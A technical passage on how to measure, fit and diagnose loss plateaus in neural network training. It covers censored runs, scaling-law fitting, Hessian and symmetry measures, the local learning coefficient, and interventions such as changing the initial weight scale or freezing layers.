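Comparing an experiment with gradient flow requires converting steps to flow time by multiplying them by the learning rate. Two runs at different learning rates can test whether this conversion holds. When Reddy and colleagues varied the learning rate tenfold, the product at the end of the plateau stayed between 0.52 and 0.55. The conversion fails with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. Zucchet and colleagues measure plateau length in flow time for their minimal model and in steps for their transformers, so the constants in the two sets of power laws are not comparable.

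### What to hold fixed in a size sweep

The learning rate is the hardest factor to control, because the highest usable rate often falls as the system grows, as it does in committee machines. Experimenters can either use one rate that works for the largest system or retune the rate at each size with the same search. For the recall task, Zucchet and colleagues chose between 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001, because large vocabularies and many pairs needed smaller rates. With a grid this coarse, the chosen rate can be about a third of the highest usable one, which can distort a short sweep. If the search picks the rate with the shortest plateau, the reported lengths should come from runs with new seeds, because the selected runs probably had short plateaus partly by chance.

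Networks with separate learning rates for different layers need extra care because each rate can affect the plateau's length. Reddy and colleagues could measure a plateau in 43 of 72 runs, and in those runs its length scaled as the −0.40 power of the hidden layers' rate and the −0.60 power of the output layer's. Lowering only the hidden rate by a factor of ten would therefore make the plateau 2.5 times as long with no change in size.

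| Factor | How it can distort the trend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weight scale | Layers may pass on weaker signals as they get wider | Keep each layer's signal strength constant |
| Output normalisation | Dividing the output by √K slows every update K-fold | Use one convention and state it |
| Batch size | Changes both the noise and the data per step | Fix it, then repeat the sweep at a second value |
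| Data per item | A fixed dataset leaves fewer examples per item or weight | Keep the ratio constant or use fresh examples |
| Task difficulty | A larger teacher gives the student more to learn | Vary the task and the network separately |

The initial scale affects plateau length even when the dependence is only logarithmic. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) predicts that the delay in grokking, measured on the model's own timescale, grows as the logarithm of one over the initial signal. An initialisation scheme that shrinks this signal at larger sizes would therefore lengthen the delay with size, in addition to any other effect of size. The overlap between random vectors in d dimensions also shrinks, as 1/√d, but this is part of the problem's geometry, so a size sweep should not remove it.

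### Runs that never escape

If training stops before a run leaves the plateau, the plateau's length is unknown but exceeds the length of the run. Statisticians call this a right-censored observation. Some of Zucchet and colleagues' hardest runs had not left the plateau after 50,000 steps, and the plateau lengths measured by Baherwani and colleagues levelled off at their 10,000-step cap.

Leaving out the failed runs makes plateaus look shorter. When most failures occur at large sizes, it also makes plateau length appear to grow more slowly with size. The table assumes that the true median length is proportional to size, that length varies by about 50% across seeds, and that training stops at 10,000 steps.

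| Relative size | True median | Runs that escape | Median of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 99% | 2,990 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 85% | 5,450 |
| 4 | 12,000 | 36% | 7,580 |

The median of the successful runs grows by a factor of 2.5 instead of 4, so the exponent appears to be 0.67 instead of 1. A median over all runs avoids this bias as long as more than half of them escape, because it does not depend on the exact lengths of the slowest runs. At the largest size here, we can conclude only that the median exceeds 10,000.

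In the Pythia models, the failures occurred at small sizes, so averaging only the successful runs would understate how much earlier the larger models learn.

When runs stop at different times, the Kaplan–Meier estimator gives the share still on the plateau at each moment, known as the survival curve. *Too much information* (2022) applies it to programs that solve logic formulas, some of which the researchers had to stop early. The curve starts at 1. At each escape, multiply it by

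1 − (escapes at that time)/(runs still under observation on the plateau).

Suppose that three of five runs escape after 2,000, 4,000 and 7,000 steps, one crashes on the plateau at step 3,000, and one is still there at step 10,000. The survival curve falls to 0.80, then 0.53, then 0.27, so the median escape time is 7,000 steps. Dropping the two incomplete runs would give 4,000. The method assumes that the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to how soon it would have escaped, so stopping runs that look unlikely to escape would bias the result. A curve that levels off well above zero may mean that some runs are at local minima.

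The mean is harder to recover because, as *Neural Model-based Optimization with Right-Censored Observations* (2020) notes, the mean of a survival curve is not well defined if the longest observation is censored. One substitute is the restricted mean, the average time on the plateau up to a fixed limit. If every run at some size is still on the plateau at the limit, the restricted mean equals the limit. *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026) points out that a ratio to that value is then a comparison with the limit, not with an observed escape time.

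A method by Schmee and Hahn can fit a curve to censored data. It first fits a model to all the values, then replaces each censored value with the average the model predicts for values beyond the cutoff, and repeats both steps. Because plateau lengths often vary by a constant percentage, it makes sense to apply the method to their logarithms. The filled-in values follow whichever law the researcher assumed, so they are not evidence for that law.

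### Logarithm, power law or exponential

Each candidate law appears as a straight line on a different plot. A logarithmic law is straight on a plot of plateau length against the logarithm of size. A power law is straight on a plot of the logarithm of plateau length against the logarithm of size, and an exponential law is straight on a plot of the logarithm of plateau length against size.

Over a short range, a logarithm and a weak power law are almost impossible to tell apart. From d = 100 to d = 1,000, ln d and d^0.176 both grow by a factor of 1.5. At d = 10,000, ln d is 2.0 times its value at d = 100 and d^0.176 is 2.25 times its value there, a gap of about 12%. Changing to a unit that multiplies both by d does not help, because d·ln d and d^1.176 differ by the same percentage.

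A high R², the share of the variation that a fit explains, is weak evidence that the fitted law is correct. If a plateau's length followed x·ln x exactly, a power law fitted from x = 1,000 to 100,000 would have an exponent of 1.11 and an R² above 0.9999. Zucchet and colleagues' approximate formula for their minimal model contains such a logarithm, yet a pure power law fitted their simulations with an R² of 0.999. The exponents are more informative here, because a logarithmic factor would have raised them to roughly 0.55 for d and 1.1 for T, whereas the fitted values were 0.49 and 0.99. Over Sahasrabudhe's range, a power law fitted to D·ln D would have an exponent of 1.11, just below the confidence interval around the reported exponent of 1.19.

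A wider range of sizes helps far more than extra seeds. The next table shows how many seeds are needed at each size for the misfit of the best power law to be twice its standard error. It assumes that the true law is ln d and that the sweep has one size per decade, starting at d = 100.

| Largest d | Decades | Seeds if they vary by 10% | Seeds if they vary by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 18 | 156 |
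| 100,000 | 3 | 5 | 43 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 3 | 19 |

About twice as many seeds would give an 80% chance of detecting the misfit at the usual 5% significance level. Since results varied by 22% to 71% across Sahasrabudhe's seeds, separating a logarithm from a weak power law realistically takes four decades of size and around 40 seeds per size. An added constant can make the two harder to separate. If the wait is ln d + 5, the gap at d = 10,000 shrinks from 12% to 4%.

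Telling steeper power laws apart takes much less data. With a spread of 30% and five seeds at each of two sizes a factor of ten apart, the standard error of the exponent is 0.08, which easily separates d² from d³. But two sizes cannot show that the growth is a power law. In a study of word frequencies, *The brevity law as a scaling law* (2019) calls a power law questionable when the data span less than one order of magnitude, because other forms could fit just as well. Error bars are also unreliable with very few seeds. The bootstrap, a common method, resamples the seeds with replacement, and three seeds allow only ten distinct resamples, compared with 126 for five.

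Exponential growth can show up in a much shorter sweep. Suppose the wait triples when a delay grows from 50 to 100 steps. From 100 to 200 steps, a power law predicts another tripling, but an exponential predicts a ninefold increase. Even with a 30% spread between seeds, two seeds at each of the three delays make this difference about twice its standard error. Detecting a weaker exponential this clearly takes more seeds, 65 per delay if the first doubling lengthens the wait by only 20%.

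An upward bend on a plot of log plateau length against log size can come from exponential growth or from a fixed learning rate that is close to the highest usable rate for the largest systems. A cap on training time can flatten the curve and hide exponential growth. Rerunning the largest size with a lower learning rate and a longer time cap tests for both problems.

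## Testing which mechanism causes a plateau

Different mechanisms can produce the same growth law. The number of samples needed to leave the plateau grows as d·ln d when the hidden units of a committee machine have to specialise, and also when a single unit has to find a hidden direction with information exponent 2. To tell such mechanisms apart, researchers can measure the network during the plateau, or change something and check whether the plateau's length changes as the suspected mechanism predicts. Measurements take less work, but many mechanisms share the same symptoms, so interventions usually give stronger evidence.

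### Gradient size and noise

The average gradient is small near any saddle, so a small gradient norm does little to identify the mechanism. The signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the average gradient with the gradient's variation between batches, is more informative. This ratio is tiny in a noise-dominated search. Small initial weights shrink the signal and the noise together because, for every training example, the gradient on each weight in a chain contains the product of the other weights. Making the weights ten times smaller therefore lengthens the plateau but leaves the ratio roughly unchanged.

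Noise can also inflate the measured gradient norm. For a hidden direction with information exponent 3 and d = 1,000, the average gradient at a random start has a squared length of about 10⁻⁶. The gradient from a single example has a squared length of about 1,000, so even after averaging over 10,000 examples, noise adds about 0.1 to the squared length. Taking the inner product of average gradients from two separate sets of examples removes this bias, but each set still needs about 30 million examples to reveal the signal. If the hidden direction is known, measuring the gradient only along that direction requires one million.

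Measuring curvature cannot replace this test. *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* (2025) describes networks in which noise comes to dominate the optimizer's steps even though the curvature of the loss still looks healthy.

### The lowest Hessian eigenvalue

A negative eigenvalue of the loss Hessian shows that the network is not at a local minimum. All strict saddles have one, including those where the units of a narrow committee machine are unspecialised. Rawal and DeWeese point out that a degenerate saddle in a deep network with small weights may not have one.

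Tracking the Hessian's lowest eigenvalue over time can distinguish the two cases. Near a strict saddle, the eigenvalue stays roughly constant until the escape. In a chain of three equal weights w, the loss near w = 0 is a constant minus Γw³, where Γ is the input-output correlation, and the lowest eigenvalue is −2Γw. This eigenvalue is zero at the saddle and only −0.02 when Γ = 1 and w = 0.01, but its magnitude grows in proportion to the weights as they escape.

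The lowest eigenvalue is hard to measure accurately when the escape direction is shallow. On the plateau of Sahasrabudhe's selector task, the largest eigenvalue was about 560 times the size of the lowest one at a representative checkpoint. Averaged over the plateau, the ratio was about 12,000, so the lowest eigenvalue must have been much closer to zero at some checkpoints. Its sign was more reliable. The estimate stayed negative on the plateau across batches of 256 to 2,048 examples and became slightly positive after training converged. Measuring the converged network is a useful control because it checks that the method doesn't always return a small negative number.

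### Similarity between units

If a plateau comes from unspecialised units, those units should start to differ when it ends. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, measure this with the symmetry-breaking distance

Δ = ‖θ − Pθ‖².

Here θ contains the network's weights, and P replaces them with the nearest weights that a given symmetry leaves unchanged. For the symmetry that swaps hidden units i and j, P gives both units the average of their weights, so

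Δ_ij = ½·‖θ_i − θ_j‖²,

where θ_i contains the incoming and outgoing weights of unit i.

They treated a symmetry as broken once its distance passed a threshold set between 0.05 and 0.2. In a student network trained from small weights, the average distance between pairs started near 10⁻⁴. Pairs crossed the threshold at about the same times as the loss dropped steeply.

The distance depends on the size of the weights as well as their direction, so it can make different units look symmetric and equivalent units look different. Two perpendicular units with weight vectors of length 0.1 have Δ = 0.01 and would count as symmetric. Two ReLU units with incoming weights J and 2J and outgoing weights 1 and ½ compute the same function, but their Δ is 0.625 if J has length 1. Growing weights can also push pairs past the threshold when a network leaves a small-weight saddle, so crossing the threshold is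 not enough to show that units have specialised.

The cosine similarity between incoming weight vectors does not depend on their lengths, so it avoids the problem of scale. A high value after the loss seems to have settled could also reveal a plateau at a loss too low to notice, such as the one Yoshida and Okada suspected on MNIST. A low value does not rule out a plateau caused by delayed specialisation, because the units of very wide networks are not close to identical on such a plateau.

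Similarity between hidden states is a less specific measurement. Transformers have nearly parallel hidden states while they learn where to attend, but Reddy and colleagues also found them in feed-forward networks trained with fixed random feedback. Networks trained with ordinary backpropagation from the same initial weights, on the same batches, passed through the plateau's loss level without pausing. The random feedback therefore caused that plateau, even though the hidden states looked much like those of a transformer that had not yet learned where to attend.

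### Correlation with known target features

In a teacher-student model, researchers can measure the overlap between the student's weights and the teacher's directions. In a transformer, the equivalent is the share of attention on the relevant tokens, or the entropy of the attention weights, which falls as attention concentrates on fewer tokens. On the linear-map task of Baherwani and colleagues, the attention entropy of two heads fell sharply when the loss dropped.

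These measures need to separate direction from size, because a network can find the right directions before its output grows. This is called *silent alignment*, and it can bring the cosine similarity close to 1 long before the loss drops. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026), the directions converge first, and training then stays near each saddle for a time of order ln(1/ρ), where ρ is the initial weight scale.

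Conversely, looking at the weights alone can miss much of what a student network has learned. Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, measured which input directions a student's output depended on by averaging the outer products of the output's gradients with respect to the input. In long runs with ReLU teachers, 83–90% of this dependence lay in the space spanned by the teacher's directions, but only 29–50% of the student's squared weights did.

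### Probes for progress that the loss does not show

A probe tests whether the network has learned something that its output does not yet use well. One such probe shuffles the selector, and another reveals hidden progress on sparse parity by tracking the largest weight change.

Kumar's probe keeps only the input directions on which the student depends most and refits the output weights. On six ReLU tasks, this reduced the plateau loss by a factor of about 5 to 11. The useful directions were therefore already present in the student during the plateau. However, the probe also changes the hidden features, so the result does not prove that the output weights alone kept the loss high.

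A successful probe may also pick up information that was there from the start. In Reddy and colleagues' networks, the variation between inputs in the top hidden layer fell to about 3% of its initial value, yet a separate classifier could still largely recover the classes. That information came from the images, so recovering it did not show that the network was about to leave the plateau. Running the same probe at initialisation helps avoid this mistake.

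Removing components can also fail to reveal progress. Early in the plateau Sahasrabudhe studied, removing any one attention head raised the loss by at most 0.022, although one of those heads became crucial during the transition.

### Slow points in recurrent activity

To look for a ghost, researchers can search the network's possible states for places where its activity changes most slowly. Dinc and colleagues define the function

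s(x) = ½·‖dx/dt‖²

and look for its local minima. At a fixed point, s is zero. At a slow point, it is small but positive, and the slow point is a ghost if nearby activity converges on it from every direction except the one along which the activity flows.

A search with a loose numerical tolerance can misclassify a ghost as a fixed point. In the one-variable model with a delay of T = 100, s is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ at the ghost. Running the network for longer distinguishes the two, because the activity eventually leaves a ghost but stays at a stable fixed point. The search should cover checkpoints from before and after the loss drops, since finding a ghost in the trained network does not show that its formation caused the plateau.

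### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient λ comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings can give the same function. It describes how quickly the volume of nearby settings with a loss within ε of a minimum shrinks as ε decreases. This volume scales as ε^λ, up to logarithmic factors. With one weight w, a loss of w² gives λ = ½ and a loss of w⁴ gives λ = ¼, so a flatter minimum has a smaller coefficient.

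To estimate it at weights w*, researchers sample nearby weights, favouring those with low loss, and calculate

λ̂ = (n/ln n)·(average sampled loss − loss at w*),

where n is the number of training examples.

λ̂ is useful mainly because it requires no knowledge of the target or the mechanism, and it can detect differences that the Hessian misses, such as that between w⁴ and w⁶. In a small network that compresses six features into two dimensions, λ̂ rose each time the loss dropped from one plateau to the next. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites work that relates stages in the training of transformers to changes of this kind.

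*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* objects that λ̂ seldom measures the geometry of a singularity, the point where the low-loss settings meet in a degenerate way. Its example is a tanh network with one input, 128 hidden units and 256 weights that has to output zero. The theory gives λ = 64 with unlimited data, but the higher-order parts of the network's output are too small to affect the loss measurably unless n is astronomically large. At realistic n, λ̂ is far below 64 and grows roughly as (ln n)².

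The post accepts λ̂ as a measure of how many degrees of freedom matter at a given amount of data, and allows that it can reflect true geometry in some very small or highly symmetric models. Comparisons of plateaus across system sizes should therefore use the same n. Saddles cause a further problem because the theory assumes that w* is a local minimum. If the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than w*, λ̂ is too low and can be negative. A jump in λ̂ is thus reasonable evidence that training has entered a new stage, but it does not identify what caused the plateau.

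### Changing the initial weight scale

Rawal and DeWeese's law provides a direct test for small-weight saddles, which is to multiply the weight matrices of the first few layers by a common factor and measure the plateau's length again. The change in length indicates how many layers have small weights.

A power law is strong evidence for three or more small layers. The law predicts a logarithm for two small layers, but a logarithm is weaker evidence because shrinking the weights can also shrink the initial differences between hidden units, and the time they take to specialise depends logarithmically on those differences.

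Halving and doubling the weights is safer than making larger changes. Greatly shrinking the weights can create a small-weight plateau in a network that did not have one, and greatly enlarging them can put the network in the lazy regime. The test fails for layers followed by batch normalisation, which removes any constant factor from their output.

### Pushing duplicated units apart

You can test for unspecialised units by moving two similar units slightly apart while keeping their combined contribution the same to first order. The inner Hessian gives the best direction. Ding and colleagues proved that a duplicated unit sits at a saddle if the inner Hessian has a negative eigenvalue and both copies have a positive share of the output weight. Pushing the copies apart along the corresponding eigenvector then lowers the loss.

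The immediate drop is usually too small to be useful. It is only 0.0005 for an eigenvalue of −0.4, an equal split and a separation of 0.1. The change in the wait is easier to measure. If the separation grows exponentially at rate c, a tenfold larger initial separation shortens the wait by 2.3/c. Moving both units by the same amount in the same direction serves as a control and should have little effect.

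If the inner Hessian has only positive eigenvalues, the copies will drift back together. The plateau then comes from an attracting region, and a larger push may be needed to escape it.

### Planting a small correct signal

When researchers know part of the solution, they can add a little of it to the initial weights and use the escape equation to predict how the plateau's length should change. This table assumes c = 1 and that escape occurs at m₁ = 1.

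| q | m₀ = 0.001 | m₀ = 0.01 | m₀ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 999 | 99 | 9 |
| 3 | 500,000 | 5,000 | 50 |

Each tenfold increase in the signal shortens the plateau by the same amount of time when q = 1, and by a roughly constant factor when q is larger. Distinguishing these cases requires at least three signal strengths, all larger than the random signal already present. In a noise-dominated search, a stronger signal also allows a higher learning rate, so the learning rate should stay fixed during the test.

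Planting can solve more of the problem than intended. For instance, biasing attention towards the relevant tokens also gives the network information about which tokens are relevant. If two quantities have to grow together, planting only one may shorten the plateau without stopping it from lengthening as the system grows.

### Batch size and optimiser

Changing the batch size at a fixed learning rate changes the gradient noise but not the average step. If training follows the average gradient, the plateau lasts for the same number of steps at any batch size. It lasts for the same number of examples if the network mainly needs more data to average out the noise. If smaller batches increase the number of examples needed, noise may be holding training at the saddle. Sahasrabudhe favours this last explanation for the selector plateau, after testing seven others and confirming none.

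Comparing two batch sizes is not enough to show how noise affects a plateau, because the effect can reverse as the noise level changes. Noise can help training leave a strict saddle, but *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) cites a two-unit network in which noise within a certain range strengthened the plateau by synchronising the units. Sahasrabudhe suggests two more direct tests: adding random noise to the gradient equally in every direction, and measuring how much of the gradient's existing noise lies along the Hessian's escape direction.

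Switching optimiser tests whether the plateau depends on the size of the gradient. Under gradient flow, a chain of four weights with small initial size ε takes a time of order 1/ε² to leave the plateau. An idealised version of Adam, which moves every weight by a fixed amount η per step, needs about 1/η steps to bring the weights to order 1, almost regardless of ε. If Adam removes the dependence on initial scale, that supports the small-weight explanation.

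A faster optimiser does not necessarily remove the suspected cause. In Reddy and colleagues' experiments, Adam learned faster than SGD even though it made the hidden states more nearly parallel. With ghosts, momentum and adaptive step sizes can make learning fail. A meaningful comparison also requires a separate learning-rate search for each optimiser.

### Freezing layers

Freezing a layer at its trained weights tests whether the plateau comes from the time needed to learn that layer. Gopalani and Hu used this test to identify attention as the bottleneck. Their negative result for the feed-forward layer is weaker evidence, because a trained feed-forward layer may be useful only when its inputs come from trained attention.

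Freezing layers at their current weights tests whether training only the other layers can lower the loss. Kumar did this with deep ReLU networks trained by an exact version of Muon. Muon's steps don't shrink as the gradient does, because every direction of an update has equal strength. At large step sizes, the loss alternates between a higher and a lower value, so Kumar tracked the average of successive pairs of losses.

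When Kumar froze every layer after the first, this average stayed within 5% in almost all runs, at depths of 4, 8, 16 and 24 layers. But the features kept improving. Alignment with the least well learned teacher direction rose by between 0.38 and 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. In eight-layer networks, training the later layers with smaller steps than the first lowered the loss by 8–14%. Freezing the later layers at step 500 started the plateau, and unfreezing them at that step ended it. Alignment still rose in the slowly trained networks.

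This is direct evidence that a network can learn features while its loss stays flat, but freezing alone was not enough to cause the plateau. The loss fell when Kumar trained only the first layer with gradient descent or Adam after partial pretraining. The approximation used in practical versions of Muon and the momentum settings Kumar tried also disrupted the effect in deep networks.

Kumar's linear model explains why the optimiser matters. Its loss settles near μη²/4, where μ is the largest input variance and η is the learning rate, so halving η lowers the plateau to a quarter of its height. If a plateau falls in this way, it is caused by steps that are too large, and a smaller learning rate will help more than a longer run.

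### Predictions side by side

The table gives idealised predictions for a small, fixed learning rate. For ghosts, a₀ corresponds to a starting signal and sets how fast the activity initially passes the slow point.

| Mechanism | Sign during the plateau | Tenfold larger starting signal | Larger batches | Intervention to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecialised units | Similar units, at least in narrow networks | Saves a fixed time | Steps barely change | Push units apart |
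| Noise-dominated search | Average gradient far below the noise | Wait about ten times shorter for p = 3 | Fewer steps, similar number of examples | Increase the batch size |
| Small-weight saddles | Very weak signal through several layers | Fixed saving with two small layers, power law with more | Steps barely change | Change the initial scale |
| Ghost slowing | Slow point in the activity | Wait varies roughly as a₀^(5/2) | Steps barely change | Change the delay |
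| Unlearned attention | About 1/T of the attention on each relevant token | Wait about ten times shorter | Steps barely change | Supply trained attention |
| Many stored items | All items improve together before the drop | Fixed saving in the simplest model | Fewer steps, similar number of examples | Change the number of items |

Real networks can combine several rows. A transformer that stores facts, for example, also has to learn to attend to names.

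### A worked diagnosis

A hypothetical four-layer tanh network with one output is trained by SGD on fresh examples. Its inputs are standard normal and its labels have variance 1. The plateau lasts 10,000 steps with d = 250 inputs and 20,000 with d = 500. The hidden width, learning rate and batch size are the same for both values of d.

The design already excludes ghosts, attention and stored items. The fixed learning rate also matters, because halving it for the larger network could have caused the doubling through smaller steps alone.

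The first two measurements need no further training. One is the height of the plateau. With half the squared error as the loss, a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.5 here. If the plateau is at 0.5, the network has learned almost nothing. Unspecialised units are then an unlikely cause, because a network with unspecialised units usually reaches its plateau after learning the linear part of the target. A much lower plateau would rule out the saddle at zero.

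The other is Γ, the length of the average of label times input. With 100,000 examples and 500 inputs, sampling noise alone gives a length of about 0.07, so the estimate should again combine two separate sets of examples. There are three informative outcomes:

- If Γ is indistinguishable from zero, the escape law for small weights does not apply, and a hidden direction with p ≥ 2 or a similar higher-order target becomes the main suspect.
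- If Γ halves when d doubles, the weaker correlation is enough to explain the longer wait.
- If Γ is clearly above zero and the same at both sizes, neither explanation fits.

Suppose the plateau is at 0.5 and Γ is 0.5 at both sizes. Small-weight saddles are then the leading explanation, but noise could still be slowing the escape. The next two tests use the larger network, with at least five seeds each. The predictions for the second test assume that each small layer initially passes on a tenth of the signal.

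| Test | Wait in steps | What the outcome rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size four times larger | About 5,000 | Training that already follows the average gradient |
| | About 20,000 | Gradient noise as the main cause |
| Initial weights doubled | About 20,000 | Small weights as the main cause |
| | About 14,000 | Three or more small layers |
| | About 9,000 | Any number of small layers other than three |
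| | About 5,000 | Fewer than four small layers |

If the larger batch changes nothing and doubling the weights cuts the wait to about 5,000 steps, all four layers start with small weights. The wait then scales as 1/ε², and it may depend on d because of how the code initialises the weights. If the code draws every layer's weights with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√d, doubling d divides ε by √2 and doubles the wait.

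Training the 500-input network with the same weight scale as the 250-input one would test this. If the plateau then lasts about 10,000 steps, that would mean the initialisation caused the growth. A plateau still near 20,000 steps would rule out that explanation. A length in between would suggest that a second mechanism also depends on d, in which case the batch-size and planted-signal tests are worth repeating with the weight scale held fixed.
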